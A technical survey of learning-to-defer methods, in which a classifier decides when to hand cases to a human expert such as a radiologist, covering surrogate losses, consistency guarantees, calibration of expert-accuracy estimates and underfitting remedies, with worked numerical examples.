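The separate method and the 2023 joint loss differed by at most 1.2 points on each of the nine tasks. The separate method beat the 2020 loss on six tasks and tied on one. Abstention came first on four of the nine, although it doesn't account for how the expert's accuracy varies from case to case. With the simulated expert on CIFAR-10, however, the 2023 loss beat the separate method by 79.5% to 62.1%.

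The large gains from joint training thus occur mostly with experts whom researchers designed to be excellent on some cases and useless on others. Real people's strengths are probably less sharply divided, or at least harder to learn from a few thousand examples. Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend trying the separate method first.

### Why the best pair is hard to find

Joint training is also computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version, with two labels, a linear classifier and a linear rejector. Even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair whose error rate is below 50% by a fixed margin, however small, unless NP = RP. Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, because it would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge range of problems that seem to have none. Without deferral, linear programming quickly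 finds an error-free linear classifier if one exists.

The proof uses an expert who always answers "normal", so the system answers "abnormal" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier labels it abnormal. With two features per case, this means the case lies on a certain side of each of two lines. An error-free system therefore requires two lines whose overlapping sides contain all the abnormal cases and none of the normal ones. Earlier work had shown that finding such lines is hard, even approximately.

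For problems of moderate size there is an exact method, which turns the search into a mixed-integer linear programme. This is a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case i gets a variable r_i, which is 1 if the system defers, and a variable t_i, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The system's error on the case is

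(1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · 1[m_i ≠ y_i]

The first term multiplies two unknowns, so it isn't linear. But when both are 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and t_i − r_i. The method replaces the product with a new variable φ_i and two linear constraints, φ_i ≥ 0 and φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i. Minimising the total pushes φ_i down to the larger of these two bounds. Further constraints tie r_i and t_i to the two linear boundaries, and they assume that no case lies too close to either. A cap on referrals, or a requirement of equal error rates for two groups, takes one more line.

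Mozannar and colleagues tested the exact method on 1,000 noisy artificial cases, for which the best possible error rate was 7.5%. Its error rate on new cases was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for their own surrogate loss and 21.4% for the best older method. The exact method finds the best classifier and rejector only for the training cases, so it can still overfit. Its running time also grows with the number of cases, which rules out large datasets. The hardness result concerns the worst case, however. On artificial data for which an error-free classifier and rejector existed, ordinary gradient descent on the 2023 loss found pairs that made no training errors.

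### A classifier without a fallback

A jointly trained classifier may be very poor on the cases it leaves to the expert. In the two-rule example, if the expert falls ill and the system has to answer every case, Rule 2 scores 63.5%, down from the team's 97.1%. Rule 1, the classifier from separate training, would score 78%.

Joint training with the 2023 loss does not penalize the classifier for a wrong label if the system defers and the human is right. Charusaie and colleagues note that their formulation leaves the classifier's answer undefined when the system defers, and they fill it with an arbitrary label.

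This also matters when experts become less available or are replaced. If a hospital raises coverage because two radiologists are on leave, the classifier has to handle some extra cases that it never properly learned. Replacing a radiologist with one who has different weaknesses causes a similar problem, because the classifier specialised in the cases where the previous radiologist was weak.

Mozannar and colleagues partly remedy this by adding the ordinary cross-entropy on every training case to the loss, so the classifier also learns something about the deferred cases. But the more weight this term has, the less the classifier adapts to the human, and at the extreme the system behaves like plain abstention. The combined loss also no longer guarantees an error-free classifier and rejector where such a pair exists, so they use held-out data to tune the threshold for deferring. A stricter option,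 from Madras and colleagues in 2017, is to stop the rejector's training signal from changing the classifier. This keeps the classifier useful on its own but loses most of the benefit of training the two together. A hospital that wants both advantages could train a second classifier separately for days when no radiologist is available.

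## Loss functions that recover the optimal rule

Joint training needs a loss whose minimum gives the optimal rule. Minimizing the mixture loss of Madras and colleagues can fail to give that rule, even with unlimited data.

Suppose 70% of the images that look like x are normal and 30% are abnormal. Mozannar and Sontag analyse a version of the mixture loss that uses cross-entropy for the classifier and plain error for the expert. On these images the classifier's error rate can be as low as 0.30, but its average cross-entropy can't go below 0.61. Minimising this loss therefore sends them to any expert whose error rate is below 0.61, even one who guesses at random and is wrong half the time.

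### What consistency promises

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. More exactly, whenever the expected surrogate loss of a sequence of scoring functions approaches the lowest value any function can reach, their expected deferral loss must also approach its lowest value, which is the error rate of the optimal rule. Many papers call this property Bayes consistency. The separate method of comparing two confidences has this property, but the mixture loss does not.

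A consistent surrogate loss can still produce a poor deferral rule in practice. With a finite training set, a network can bring the surrogate loss close to zero on the training images and still make mistakes on new ones. With a limited class of models, such as straight lines, the function that minimises the surrogate within the class may be far from the one that minimises the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result about ordinary two-label classification that if even the best straight line makes some errors, the line that minimises a convex surrogate can have an arbitrarily high error rate. Consistency also does not ensure that training reaches the minimum.

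### Deferral as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag built the first consistent loss for learning to defer with any number of labels. The model computes scores g_1 to g_K for the K labels and a score g_⊥ for deferring. Softmax turns these scores into shares s_1 to s_K and s_⊥, and the system chooses the option with the largest share.

Learning to defer is a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which each option has its own loss and the aim is to pick the option with the lowest. Predicting the true label has a loss of 0, and predicting any other label has a loss of 1. Deferring has a loss of 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. Ordinary classification has exactly one option with zero loss, but here there are two when the expert is right.

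For problems of this kind, Mozannar and Sontag propose the loss

−Σ_i (c_max − c_i) · log s_i

where c_i is the cost of option i and c_max is the highest cost of any option on that case. The weight c_max − c_i is the amount that option i saves compared with the worst option. Some label is always wrong, so c_max is 1. Every option that would be right then has weight 1, and every other option has weight 0. That leaves two terms:

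L_CE = −log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_⊥

Lowering the first term raises the share of the true label. Lowering the second term raises the share of deferral, but only on cases where the expert was right. The loss depends on whether the expert erred, not on which wrong label the expert gave. Implementing the method requires one extra output unit and changes to a few lines of code.

To find the minimum for an image x, average the loss over the true label and the expert's decision:

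−Σ_k P(y = k | x) · log s_k − P(m = y | x) · log s_⊥

The slope of −log s_j with respect to the score g_i is s_i − 1 if i and j are the same option, and s_i otherwise. The weights in the average add up to 1 + P(m = y | x), so the slopes of the average are

- for label k: (1 + P(m = y | x)) · s_k − P(y = k | x)
- for deferral: (1 + P(m = y | x)) · s_⊥ − P(m = y | x)

The loss is convex in the scores, which means that it is bowl-shaped and has its minimum where every slope is zero. Setting the slopes to zero gives

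s_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

s_⊥ = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

All the shares have the same denominator, so they rank the options in the same order as the probabilities. Deferral has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label, which is the optimal rule.

Take the image that is normal with probability 0.7 and abnormal with probability 0.3, and suppose the human is right with probability 0.8. The denominator is 1.8. "Normal" gets a share of 0.389, "abnormal" 0.167 and deferral 0.444, so the system defers. If the human were right with probability 0.6, the shares would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the system would answer "normal" itself.

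The slopes also show how training reaches that point. If all three shares start at one third and the human is right 80% of the time, the slopes are −0.1 for "normal", 0.3 for "abnormal" and −0.2 for deferral. A training step moves each score against its slope, so it raises the deferral score most, raises the "normal" score a little and lowers the "abnormal" score.

### Discounting the cases that the expert gets right

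The adjustable weight that made such a difference in Mozannar and Sontag's artificial data is a number α on the first term:

L_α = −(α · 1[m = y] + 1[m ≠ y]) · log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_⊥

With α = 1 this is the original loss, and with any other value it is no longer consistent.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the expert's chance of being right on x is the same whichever label is true. The weight of label k in the average then shrinks from P(y = k | x) to

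P(y = k | x) · (1 − (1 − α) · P(m = y | x))

while the weight of deferral stays at P(m = y | x). Any α below 1 therefore tilts the system towards deferring. Suppose that the best label is right 90% of the time and the human 60%. With α = 1 the system compares 0.9 with 0.6 and keeps the case. With α = 0.5 it compares 0.63 with 0.6 and still keeps it. With α = 0 it compares 0.36 with 0.6 and defers, which costs 30 points of accuracy on such cases. The decision flips at an α of about 0.44.

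A low α does no harm when the expert is either nearly perfect or much worse than the classifier, since the comparison then isn't close. This was true of the simulated experts on CIFAR-10, which Mozannar and Sontag made perfect on between 1 and 9 classes. In each case, α = 0.5 gave a more accurate system than α = 1, by up to 1.3 points, although only α = 1 is consistent. On the classes that the expert knows perfectly, a perfect classifier would tie with the expert. The lower α breaks the tie in favour of the expert, which is the right choice because the real classifier makes mistakes.

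A low α is riskier when the radiologist's accuracy is between 60% and 90% on every kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing both α and the deferral threshold on held-out data.

### One yes-or-no question per option

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, keep the K + 1 scores but drop the softmax that ties them together. Each score answers a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is this image normal?" or "will the expert be right?". Their one-versus-all loss adds up the losses on all the questions:

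L_OvA = φ(g_y) + Σ_{k ≠ y} φ(−g_k) + 1[m = y] · φ(g_⊥) + 1[m ≠ y] · φ(−g_⊥)

Here φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), which is close to zero when t is large and positive. The first term is small if the score of the true label is high, and the second is small if the scores of the other labels are low. The last two terms do the same for the question about the expert.

When the loss is minimized, the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) turns each score into the probability of a "yes". In the example, the scores 0.85, −0.85 and 1.39 give probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Deferral has the highest score, so the system defers. The loss is consistent for any φ that is strictly proper, meaning that φ's average is lowest only at the true probability.

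One drawback is that the label probabilities need not add up to one, because the questions are separate. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or when some labels are much rarer than others. But in the later benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, the one-versus-all loss beat the softmax loss by 0.1 to 2.5 points on six of the nine tasks with real human decisions, and tied on two.

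### A recipe for more losses

The softmax loss also belongs to a family that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive by rewriting the deferral loss. With one expert, let ŷ be the option that the system picks out of all K + 1, and let c be the cost of deferring on this case, between 0 and 1. The loss on the case is then

1[ŷ ≠ y] + (1 − c) · 1[ŷ ≠ ⊥] − (1 − c)

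If the system picks the true label, the first term is 0 and the other two cancel, so the loss is 0. If it picks a wrong label, the loss is 1. If it defers, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, which leaves c.

The last term doesn't depend on what the system does, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors over K + 1 options, one with the true label as the target and the other with "defer" as the target. Replacing each with a consistent classification loss ℓ gives

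L = ℓ(g, y) + (1 − c) · ℓ(g, ⊥)

When ℓ is the cross-entropy and c is the expert's error, this is exactly Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Alternatively, ℓ can be the generalised cross-entropy, (1 − s^a) / a with a between 0 and 1, which penalises confident mistakes less. The cost c can also reflect how serious the expert's mistake is.

### How a consistent loss can miss an error-free solution

Training searches a limited class of models, so a guarantee for that class would be more useful than one that holds only over all possible functions. Realizable consistency is one such guarantee. If the class contains a classifier and rejector that together have zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within the class must find such a pair.

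Mozannar and colleagues prove that the softmax loss lacks this property. Retold with X-rays, their counterexample has four groups of images:

| Group | Share of images | True label | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | healthy | always right |
| B | 1/4 | fracture | always wrong |
| C | 1/8 | healthy | always wrong |
| D | 1/4 | pneumonia | always wrong |

The model class is very restricted. Each model assigns one group to each of the four options (three labels and deferral). An option scores t on its assigned group and 0 on the other three groups, with the same t for all options.

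An error-free solution exists. The model assigns its score to "fracture" on group B, "healthy" on group C, "pneumonia" on group D and deferral on group A. The human then reads group A without mistakes, and the classifier labels the other groups correctly.

The lowest softmax loss that this solution can reach, at the best value of t, is 1.22. Moving the score for "healthy" from group C to group A lowers the loss to 0.94 at the same t, and the loss approaches 0.69 as t grows. But all the options now have equal scores on group C, so the system can only guess there and gets most of those images wrong. Minimising the softmax loss therefore never produces the error-free solution.

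The problem is the term −log s_y, which still applies to group A even though the human reads those images. The model can give "healthy" a high score on only one of the two groups, and group A is three times as large as group C. A more flexible model could give it a high score on both, which would remove the conflict. The one-versus-all loss isn't realizable-consistent either.

### The realizable surrogate

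The newer loss of Mozannar and colleagues, which the previous section compared with its rivals, puts both shares inside a single logarithm:

L_RS = −2 · log(s_y + 1[m = y] · s_⊥)

When the human is wrong, the loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the human is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the true label's share and the deferral option's share, so it can be zero even if the true label has no share.

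In the X-ray example, the loss of the error-free solution approaches zero as t grows. The loss of the rival solution cannot approach zero, because the share of "healthy" on group C stays at one quarter.

The general proof works the same way. With base-2 logarithms, L_RS is never smaller than the deferral loss. Suppose the class is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, as with linear models. Scaling up an error-free solution then brings L_RS as close to zero as desired. The minimum of L_RS must therefore be zero, and a system with zero L_RS has zero deferral loss.

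The drawback of L_RS is that it isn't convex. For linear models this seems unavoidable, because training could minimise a convex loss efficiently, and the hardness result in the previous section rules out an efficient method unless NP = RP.

### Can one loss have both properties?

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that L_RS is consistent, and they left open the problem of finding any loss with both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, took this up with a broader family:

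L_Ψ = 1[m ≠ y] · Ψ(s_y) + 1[m = y] · Ψ(s_y + s_⊥)

Here Ψ is a decreasing function that falls to zero as its argument approaches one. Choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives half of L_RS, and Ψ(t) = 1 − t gives a version based on the mean absolute error. They prove that both losses are realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling. They also prove that both are consistent, so the answer to the question about L_RS is yes.

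The mean-absolute-error version is easy to check. Its average on an image x is

1 − Σ_k P(y = k | x) · s_k − P(m = y | x) · s_⊥

This is lowest when the option most likely to be right has the whole share, which is the optimal rule. So a loss with both properties exists.

The logarithmic version fails the same check. Suppose again that 70% of images like x are normal, and that the human is right 72% of the time whichever label is true. The optimal rule defers. Write s_1 for the share of "normal" and s_2 for the share of "abnormal". The average of half of L_RS is

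−0.196 · log s_1 − 0.084 · log s_2 − 0.504 · log(1 − s_2) − 0.216 · log(1 − s_1)

The minimum is at s_1 = 0.196 / 0.412 = 0.476 and s_2 = 0.084 / 0.588 = 0.143, which leaves 0.381 for deferral. The system therefore answers "normal" and is wrong 30% of the time instead of 28%. It would start deferring only when the human was right 75% of the time.

The 2024 theorem assumes an expert who always gives the same answer to the same x, which excludes this example, but the theorem fails even under that assumption. Suppose that 55% of images like x are normal and the radiologist calls all of them normal. The loss is then at its minimum whenever "abnormal" has a 45% share, however "normal" and deferral divide the other 55%. If they split it evenly, each gets 27.5%, so the system answers "abnormal" and is wrong 55% of the time, whereas answering "normal" or deferring would be wrong 45% of the time.

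The theorem therefore can't hold as stated for the logarithm, and L_RS is realizable-consistent but not consistent. The effect may often be small in practice, as with the two points lost in the first example.

### From surrogate regret to deferral regret

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, which training never reaches. A system's regret is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value. A regret bound shows how much deferral regret can remain when training leaves a given amount of surrogate regret.

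For the mean-absolute-error version, the argument takes only a few lines. Let v_i be the probability that option i is right, and v_best the highest of these. On a given image, the surrogate regret is

Σ_i s_i · (v_best − v_i)

The system picks the option with the largest share, and the largest of K + 1 shares is at least 1 / (K + 1). The deferral regret is therefore at most K + 1 times the surrogate regret. With ten labels, a surrogate regret of 0.001 guarantees that the system is within 1.1 percentage points of the optimum.

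For the softmax loss, the general bound by Mao and colleagues comes to

deferral regret ≤ 2 · √(2 · surrogate regret)

The square root makes this bound much weaker near the minimum. A surrogate regret of 0.0001 guarantees only that the system is within 2.8 points of the optimum, and guaranteeing that it is within one point requires a surrogate regret of 0.0000125. Nobody knows the lowest possible surrogate loss on real X-rays, so such bounds are more useful for comparing loss functions than for certifying a system.

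A loss with a better bound is not necessarily easier to train. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that, with the mean-absolute-error version, the loss's gradient with respect to each score is proportional to that option's share, so if the right option starts with a share of 0.001, training barely changes its score.

H-consistency bounds, named after the usual symbol for a class of models, apply when the model must come from a limited class. They measure regret against the best model in that class, but include an extra term, the minimizability gap. This gap is the lowest average loss that any single model in the class can reach, minus the average loss if the best model in the class could be chosen separately for each case. It is zero for the class of all functions but may be large for linear functions, in which case the bound allows a large deferral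 regret even after perfect training.

This is why the softmax loss can satisfy an H-consistency bound and still miss an error-free solution. Mao, Mohri and Zhong explain in the 2024 paper that this can't happen in ordinary classification, because the gap vanishes whenever the class contains an error-free classifier. The mixture loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent, so in learning to defer, neither guarantee implies the other.

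### Which property matters in practice

Mozannar and Sontag were unsure which property would matter more, but they took the failure of the mixture loss on CIFAR-10, where the system almost never deferred, as a hint that consistency is crucial. This is weak evidence, because the failure came from a network that had memorised its training images, and consistency does not protect against that.

Mozannar and colleagues use artificial data to argue for realizable consistency. They drew two random linear boundaries, one for the classifier and one for the rejector, and made the human perfect on one side of the rejector's boundary and wrong 30% of the time on the other, so a linear classifier and rejector could together make no errors. The mixture loss was the most accurate, followed by L_RS at 97.9%, and both are realizable-consistent. The one-versus-all loss reached 91.8% and the softmax loss 89.1%.

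When the researchers added noise, so that no error-free solution existed, the mixture loss fell to 77.4%. L_RS still led with 87.9%, about four points ahead of the one-versus-all loss, although its guarantee no longer applied. Its advantage therefore probably comes from not penalising a model that ignores the cases the human gets right, which helps a simple model whether or not an error-free solution exists.

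The advantage mostly disappears on real data. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared the losses on three datasets with recorded human decisions, averaging three runs for each:

| Loss | Hate speech | Reoffending | Small photographs | Coverage on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.60% | 66.33% | 96.27% | 64% |
| One-versus-all | 92.18% | 66.33% | 96.25% | 68% |
| General family, generalised cross-entropy | 92.05% | 66.67% | 96.75% | 66% |
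| L_RS | 91.83% | 66.00% | 96.63% | 67% |
| Mean absolute error | 91.97% | 66.83% | 96.57% | 77% |

The accuracies within each dataset differ by less than one point. On the reoffending data, the standard deviation between runs of the same method was as high as 2.3 points, so the ranking there means very little. Coverage varies more. On the photographs, the system trained with the softmax loss passed 36% of the images to a human, while the one trained with the mean absolute error passed 23%, at about the same accuracy. A hospital would probably care more about that difference than about the differences in accuracy.

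*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends these losses to several experts and reports the same pattern. The realizable-consistent losses came close to 100% accuracy on artificial data with an error-free solution, where the older losses failed, but they only matched the older losses on other data. Real human decisions and labels are so noisy that an error-free solution rarely exists.

Other researchers think that both properties don't capture how the losses behave during training. For example, in Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive loss, a deferral fee of 0.1 raises the penalty for deferring to a wrong expert to 1.1. Each wrong label's penalty is then 0.1 below that of the worst option, which gives the label a weight of 0.1. With ten labels, the true label has a weight of 1.1 and the nine wrong labels have a combined weight of 0.9. When the expert is wrong, training therefore pulls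 the true label's share towards only 55%.

The fee adds the same weight to every label, so the loss remains consistent. But according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), it also reduces the relative differences between the labels' weights, which leaves the classifier poorly trained under both the softmax and the one-versus-all loss. These differences shrink further with more labels.

Even without a fee, the softmax loss gives a case twice the total weight when the expert is right, because the true label and deferral then both count as correct. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* avoids this by using a softmax for the labels alone and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert, so whether the expert is right no longer affects how strongly each case trains the classifier's scores.

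## Estimating how likely the human is to be right

For each case, a deferral rule only compares the human's estimated chance of being right with the classifier's, so it can make the right decision even when those estimates are badly wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of images of a certain kind and the classifier is right on 70%. The system should defer to the radiologist. If it estimates the classifier's accuracy correctly, it will defer whether it estimates the radiologist's at 71% or 99%.

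But a hospital may need the number itself, for example to choose which deferred images get a second reader. If the estimate is 99% when one reading in five is wrong, a second reader will look pointless. For this purpose the estimate has to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the expert is right.

### How the softmax loss can imply a probability above 1

Write P for the expert-correctness probability and q for the share that the softmax gives to deferral. At the minimum of the softmax loss, q = P / (1 + P). Solving for P gives the estimate that the trained system implies:

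P = q / (1 − q)

A share of 0.444 corresponds to an expert who is right 80% of the time, and a share of 0.5 to one who is always right. A perfectly trained network would therefore never output a share above 0.5. But a softmax share can be anything between 0 and 1, and a share of 0.6 implies that the expert is right with probability 1.5.

Verma and Nalisnick pointed this out in 2022 with the example of a perfect expert and a classifier that cannot tell which of two labels is right. The correct shares are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferral. A network that gave deferral a share of 0.98 would also defer, and its output might even look more sensible, but the implied probability that the expert is right would be 49 instead of 1.

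The formula also magnifies small errors. If the share comes out at 0.494 instead of 0.444, the estimate rises from 80% to 98%.

Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. They rounded these estimates down to 1, which makes them valid probabilities but implies that the expert is always right on those images. The expected calibration error after rounding was 7.58%. This measure sorts cases into bins by their estimate, takes the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the expert's actual accuracy, and averages the gaps over all cases.

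Using q itself as the estimate is worse. With an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the calibration error was 37.15% for q and 3.32% for q / (1 − q). Most of q's error would remain even with perfect training, because q is only 0.5 when the expert is certain to be right. That 50-point gap on seven of the ten classes alone produces an average gap of 35 points across all ten.

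### Keeping the estimate between 0 and 1

The one-versus-all loss avoids the problem because it estimates the expert's chance of being right with a logistic function, which can't exceed 1. In the first CIFAR-10 test, it cut the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%.

Verma and Nalisnick also tested both losses on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The simulated expert, a neural network that saw each image and facts about the patient, was right 74% of the time. They compared the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The distance was 8.0 for the one-versus-all loss and 26.7 for the softmax loss.

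Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) argue in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that symmetry in the loss causes the unbounded estimates of how likely the expert is to be right. The softmax loss fits K + 1 numbers that add up to 1, but the system needs K label probabilities that add up to 1 and a separate number between 0 and 1 for the expert. They prove that any consistent loss built from a symmetric classification loss in this way, with or without a softmax, has the same problem.

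Their alternative, the asymmetric softmax, computes the label probabilities from the label scores alone. For the expert it uses

P = e^(g_⊥) / (e^(g_⊥) + Σ_k e^(g_k) − max_k e^(g_k))

where the sum and the maximum run over the labels. Subtracting the largest term keeps the two kinds of number comparable. If the deferral score equals the best label's score, the expert's estimated probability equals that label's probability, so the system still defers exactly when deferral has the highest score.

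Suppose e^g is 7 for "normal", 3 for "abnormal" and 12 for deferral. The label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert's probability of being right is 12 / (12 + 10 − 7) = 0.8, so the system defers. If the deferral value were 4.5 instead, the expert's probability would be 0.6 and the system would answer "normal".

The training loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy for the label to a binary cross-entropy for whether the expert is correct. The loss is consistent, and at its minimum the estimated probabilities for both the label and the expert's correctness are correct. The table shows the calibration errors that Cao and colleagues measured for the expert's estimated accuracy, after they capped the softmax estimates at 1.

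| Data and expert | Softmax | One-versus-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-class photographs, expert 94% right on 60 classes | 11.10% | 7.34% | 5.96% |
| 100-class photographs, expert 75% right on 60 classes | 18.70% | 6.10% | 5.58% |
| Hate speech, human labels | 3.95% | 1.73% | 1.53% |
| Noisy photographs, human labels | 22.92% | 11.57% | 8.13% |

The asymmetric softmax also deferred less. In the first row's setting, it sent 15% of images to the expert and had an error rate of 19.3%, while the ordinary softmax sent 60% and had an error rate of 18.7%.

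Symmetry doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Cao and colleagues also tested a symmetric one-versus-all loss whose estimates can exceed 1. Its calibration errors on the two tasks with human labels were 1.77% and 11.68%, almost the same as for the bounded version. And an error of 8% on the noisy photographs is still large when the human and the model may be only a few points apart.

### How deferral selects the overestimates

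Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of images of every kind and the model is right on 85%, so the best policy is never to defer. Suppose also that estimates of the radiologist's accuracy come out at 70% or 90% at random, equally often, so that their average is the correct 80%.

The system has the model's true accuracy, so it defers to the radiologist on the half of the images where the radiologist's estimated accuracy is 90%. The radiologist gets 80% of those right, and the model gets 85% of the other half right. The system therefore scores 82.5%, which is lower than the model alone and lower than the 87.5% expected from the estimates.

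A rule that defers when the human seems likely to be right tends to select cases where the human's accuracy has been overestimated. This is the winner's curse, familiar from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. If the model's confidence is noisy too, the system also tends to keep cases on which the model is overconfident.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) prove in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when deferring carries no penalty, the system's error exceeds the optimum by at most the average total error in the label probabilities plus twice the average error in the expert's estimate. In the example, this bound allows 20 points of excess error, but the actual excess is 2.5. The bound is loose because a wrong choice adds only the difference between the model's and the expert's error rates,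 however wrong the estimate was. Here that difference is 5 points, on half the images.

Recalibration would fix this example completely. The radiologist is right on 80% of the held-out images in both halves, so both estimates would move to 80% and the system would keep every image.

But calibration over all cases is not always enough. Take two equally common groups of images:

| Group | Model right | Human right | Estimate for the human |
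|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 80% |

The estimate is perfectly calibrated, since the human is right on 80% of all images. Yet the system keeps group 1 and defers group 2, when it should do the opposite. It scores 75%, while the model alone would score 80% and the optimal rule 85%.

Nalisnick and colleagues state that, in general, a calibrated rejector is optimal only if the groups on which it is calibrated are fine enough to separate cases where the human is better from cases where the model is better. They recommend giving the rejector the model's output as an input, which would fix the problem in this example because the model's confidence differs between the groups. Madras and colleagues did this in the first paper on the subject, but most later systems don't.

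The requirement is harder to meet when the human's expertise is more fine-grained. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a rejector that captured all of this detail might learn so much of what the human knows that the human would no longer be needed.

### Checking the deferred cases

A hospital can address a selection effect by checking the selected cases. To do this, it can run the rejector on images that it didn't use for training and for which it has the true label and the answers of both the expert and the model. It should then make two comparisons within the deferred set.

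The first is between the average estimate and the radiologist's actual accuracy. In the noisy example, the average estimate is 90% and the actual accuracy is 80%, although both are 80% over all the images. In the two-group example, they are 80% and 65%, although the expected calibration error over all the images is zero.

The second comparison, between the radiologist's accuracy and the model's on the same deferred images, shows whether deferring helps. In the noisy example, the model would have been right on 85% of those images, so every hundred referrals add about five errors.

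The second check needs more data. With 400 deferred images, the radiologist's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, so a 10-point gap is clear. The measured difference in accuracy between the radiologist and the model has a standard error of about 2.7 points if their mistakes are independent, so a true difference of 5 points could still be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 deferred images, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.7 points. A hospital that uses the results to adjust the threshold will need fresh images to test the adjusted system, because choosing the threshold that performed best on the old images is another form of selection.

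### When deferral weakens the classifier

Learning to defer can also reduce the model's own accuracy, because a jointly trained classifier may not learn to handle the cases it is likely to pass on. On the noisy photographs in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the one-versus-all system deferred 78% of the images and had an error rate of 14%. When it could defer at most 10%, its error rate rose to 71%.

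A deferral fee causes a different problem, called underfitting, in which the classifier does badly even on its own training images. With ten labels, a fee of 0.1 and a wrong expert, the softmax loss pushes the true label's share towards 55%, as calculated earlier. With 100 labels, that target falls to 10%, and the target for each wrong label is about 0.9%. The loss is still consistent because the true label has the highest target, but a 9-point lead is much easier to lose in a finite sample than the 100-point lead there would be without a fee.

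Narasimhan and colleagues traced the problem to this spreading of weight over wrong labels, known as label smoothing. They trained a small network on photographs from 100 classes, with a larger network as the expert. The small network's training accuracy fell significantly as they raised the fee. The one-versus-all loss had the same weakness once they extended it to include a fee.

They propose two remedies, both of which keep the fee away from the classifier.

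- Threshold correction trains the system with no fee. It uses a softmax over the labels alone and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert. The fee enters only when the system decides: it defers if the classifier's estimated error is at least the expert's estimated error plus the fee. A hospital can change the fee without any retraining.
- Rejector retraining also starts without a fee, then freezes the label scores and fits only the deferral score. The new loss on each case is (classifier's error) · φ(r) + (expert's error + fee) · φ(−r), where φ is the logistic loss and the system defers when r is positive. If the classifier errs 40% of the time, the expert errs 15% of the time and the fee is 0.1, the minimum turns r into a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25) = 0.62, so the system defers.

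Narasimhan and colleagues tested both remedies on three image collections. The experts were networks trained on only some of the classes, such as dogs. The remedies beat the older losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images. When the fee for deferring was high, the older losses did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Threshold correction did slightly better than retraining on the image collections, but worse on artificial data with a linear classifier, because a linear model couldn't estimate the label probabilities well.

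Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, wanted to avoid a second step. They observed that the older losses give extra weight to every label so that each of them can compete with a costly expert. Only the best label needs that help, since the rule compares the expert with the best label alone. Nobody knows the best label during training, so their loss gives the extra weight to whichever label the model currently prefers:

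L = ℓ(g, y) + c · 1[m ≠ y] · min_k ℓ(g, k) + (1 − c) · 1[m = y] · ℓ(g, ⊥)

Here c is the fee, and ℓ can come from the softmax, the one-versus-all loss or the asymmetric softmax. In the example with 100 labels, the target for the true label's share returns to 100% once the model prefers that label. If the model prefers a wrong label early on, training somewhat reinforces that preference, but Liu and colleagues prove that all three versions are still consistent.

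They tested the correction on the 100-class photographs, with an expert who was right 94% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the system's errors plus fees per 100 images.

| Base loss | Fee 0.1, original | Fee 0.1, corrected | Fee 0.4, original | Fee 0.4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.2 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 24.4 |
| One-versus-all | 24.7 | 22.9 | 50.7 | 25.2 |
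| Asymmetric softmax | 22.1 | 21.7 | 35.1 | 23.4 |

The gains are largest when the systems defer few images. With a fee of 0.4, the corrected systems deferred only 2% to 12% of the images, so much of the improvement comes from having a decent ordinary classifier again. Liu and colleagues also compared their losses only with others that train in a single step, so their results don't show whether the new loss beats the simpler method of adding the fee after training.

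### Rejectors that report their own uncertainty

A rejector normally answers yes or no, even when its two estimates are nearly equal or rest on very little data. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, let it return a set of answers or an interval instead. They use conformal prediction, a general method for building sets that contain the truth with a chosen frequency.

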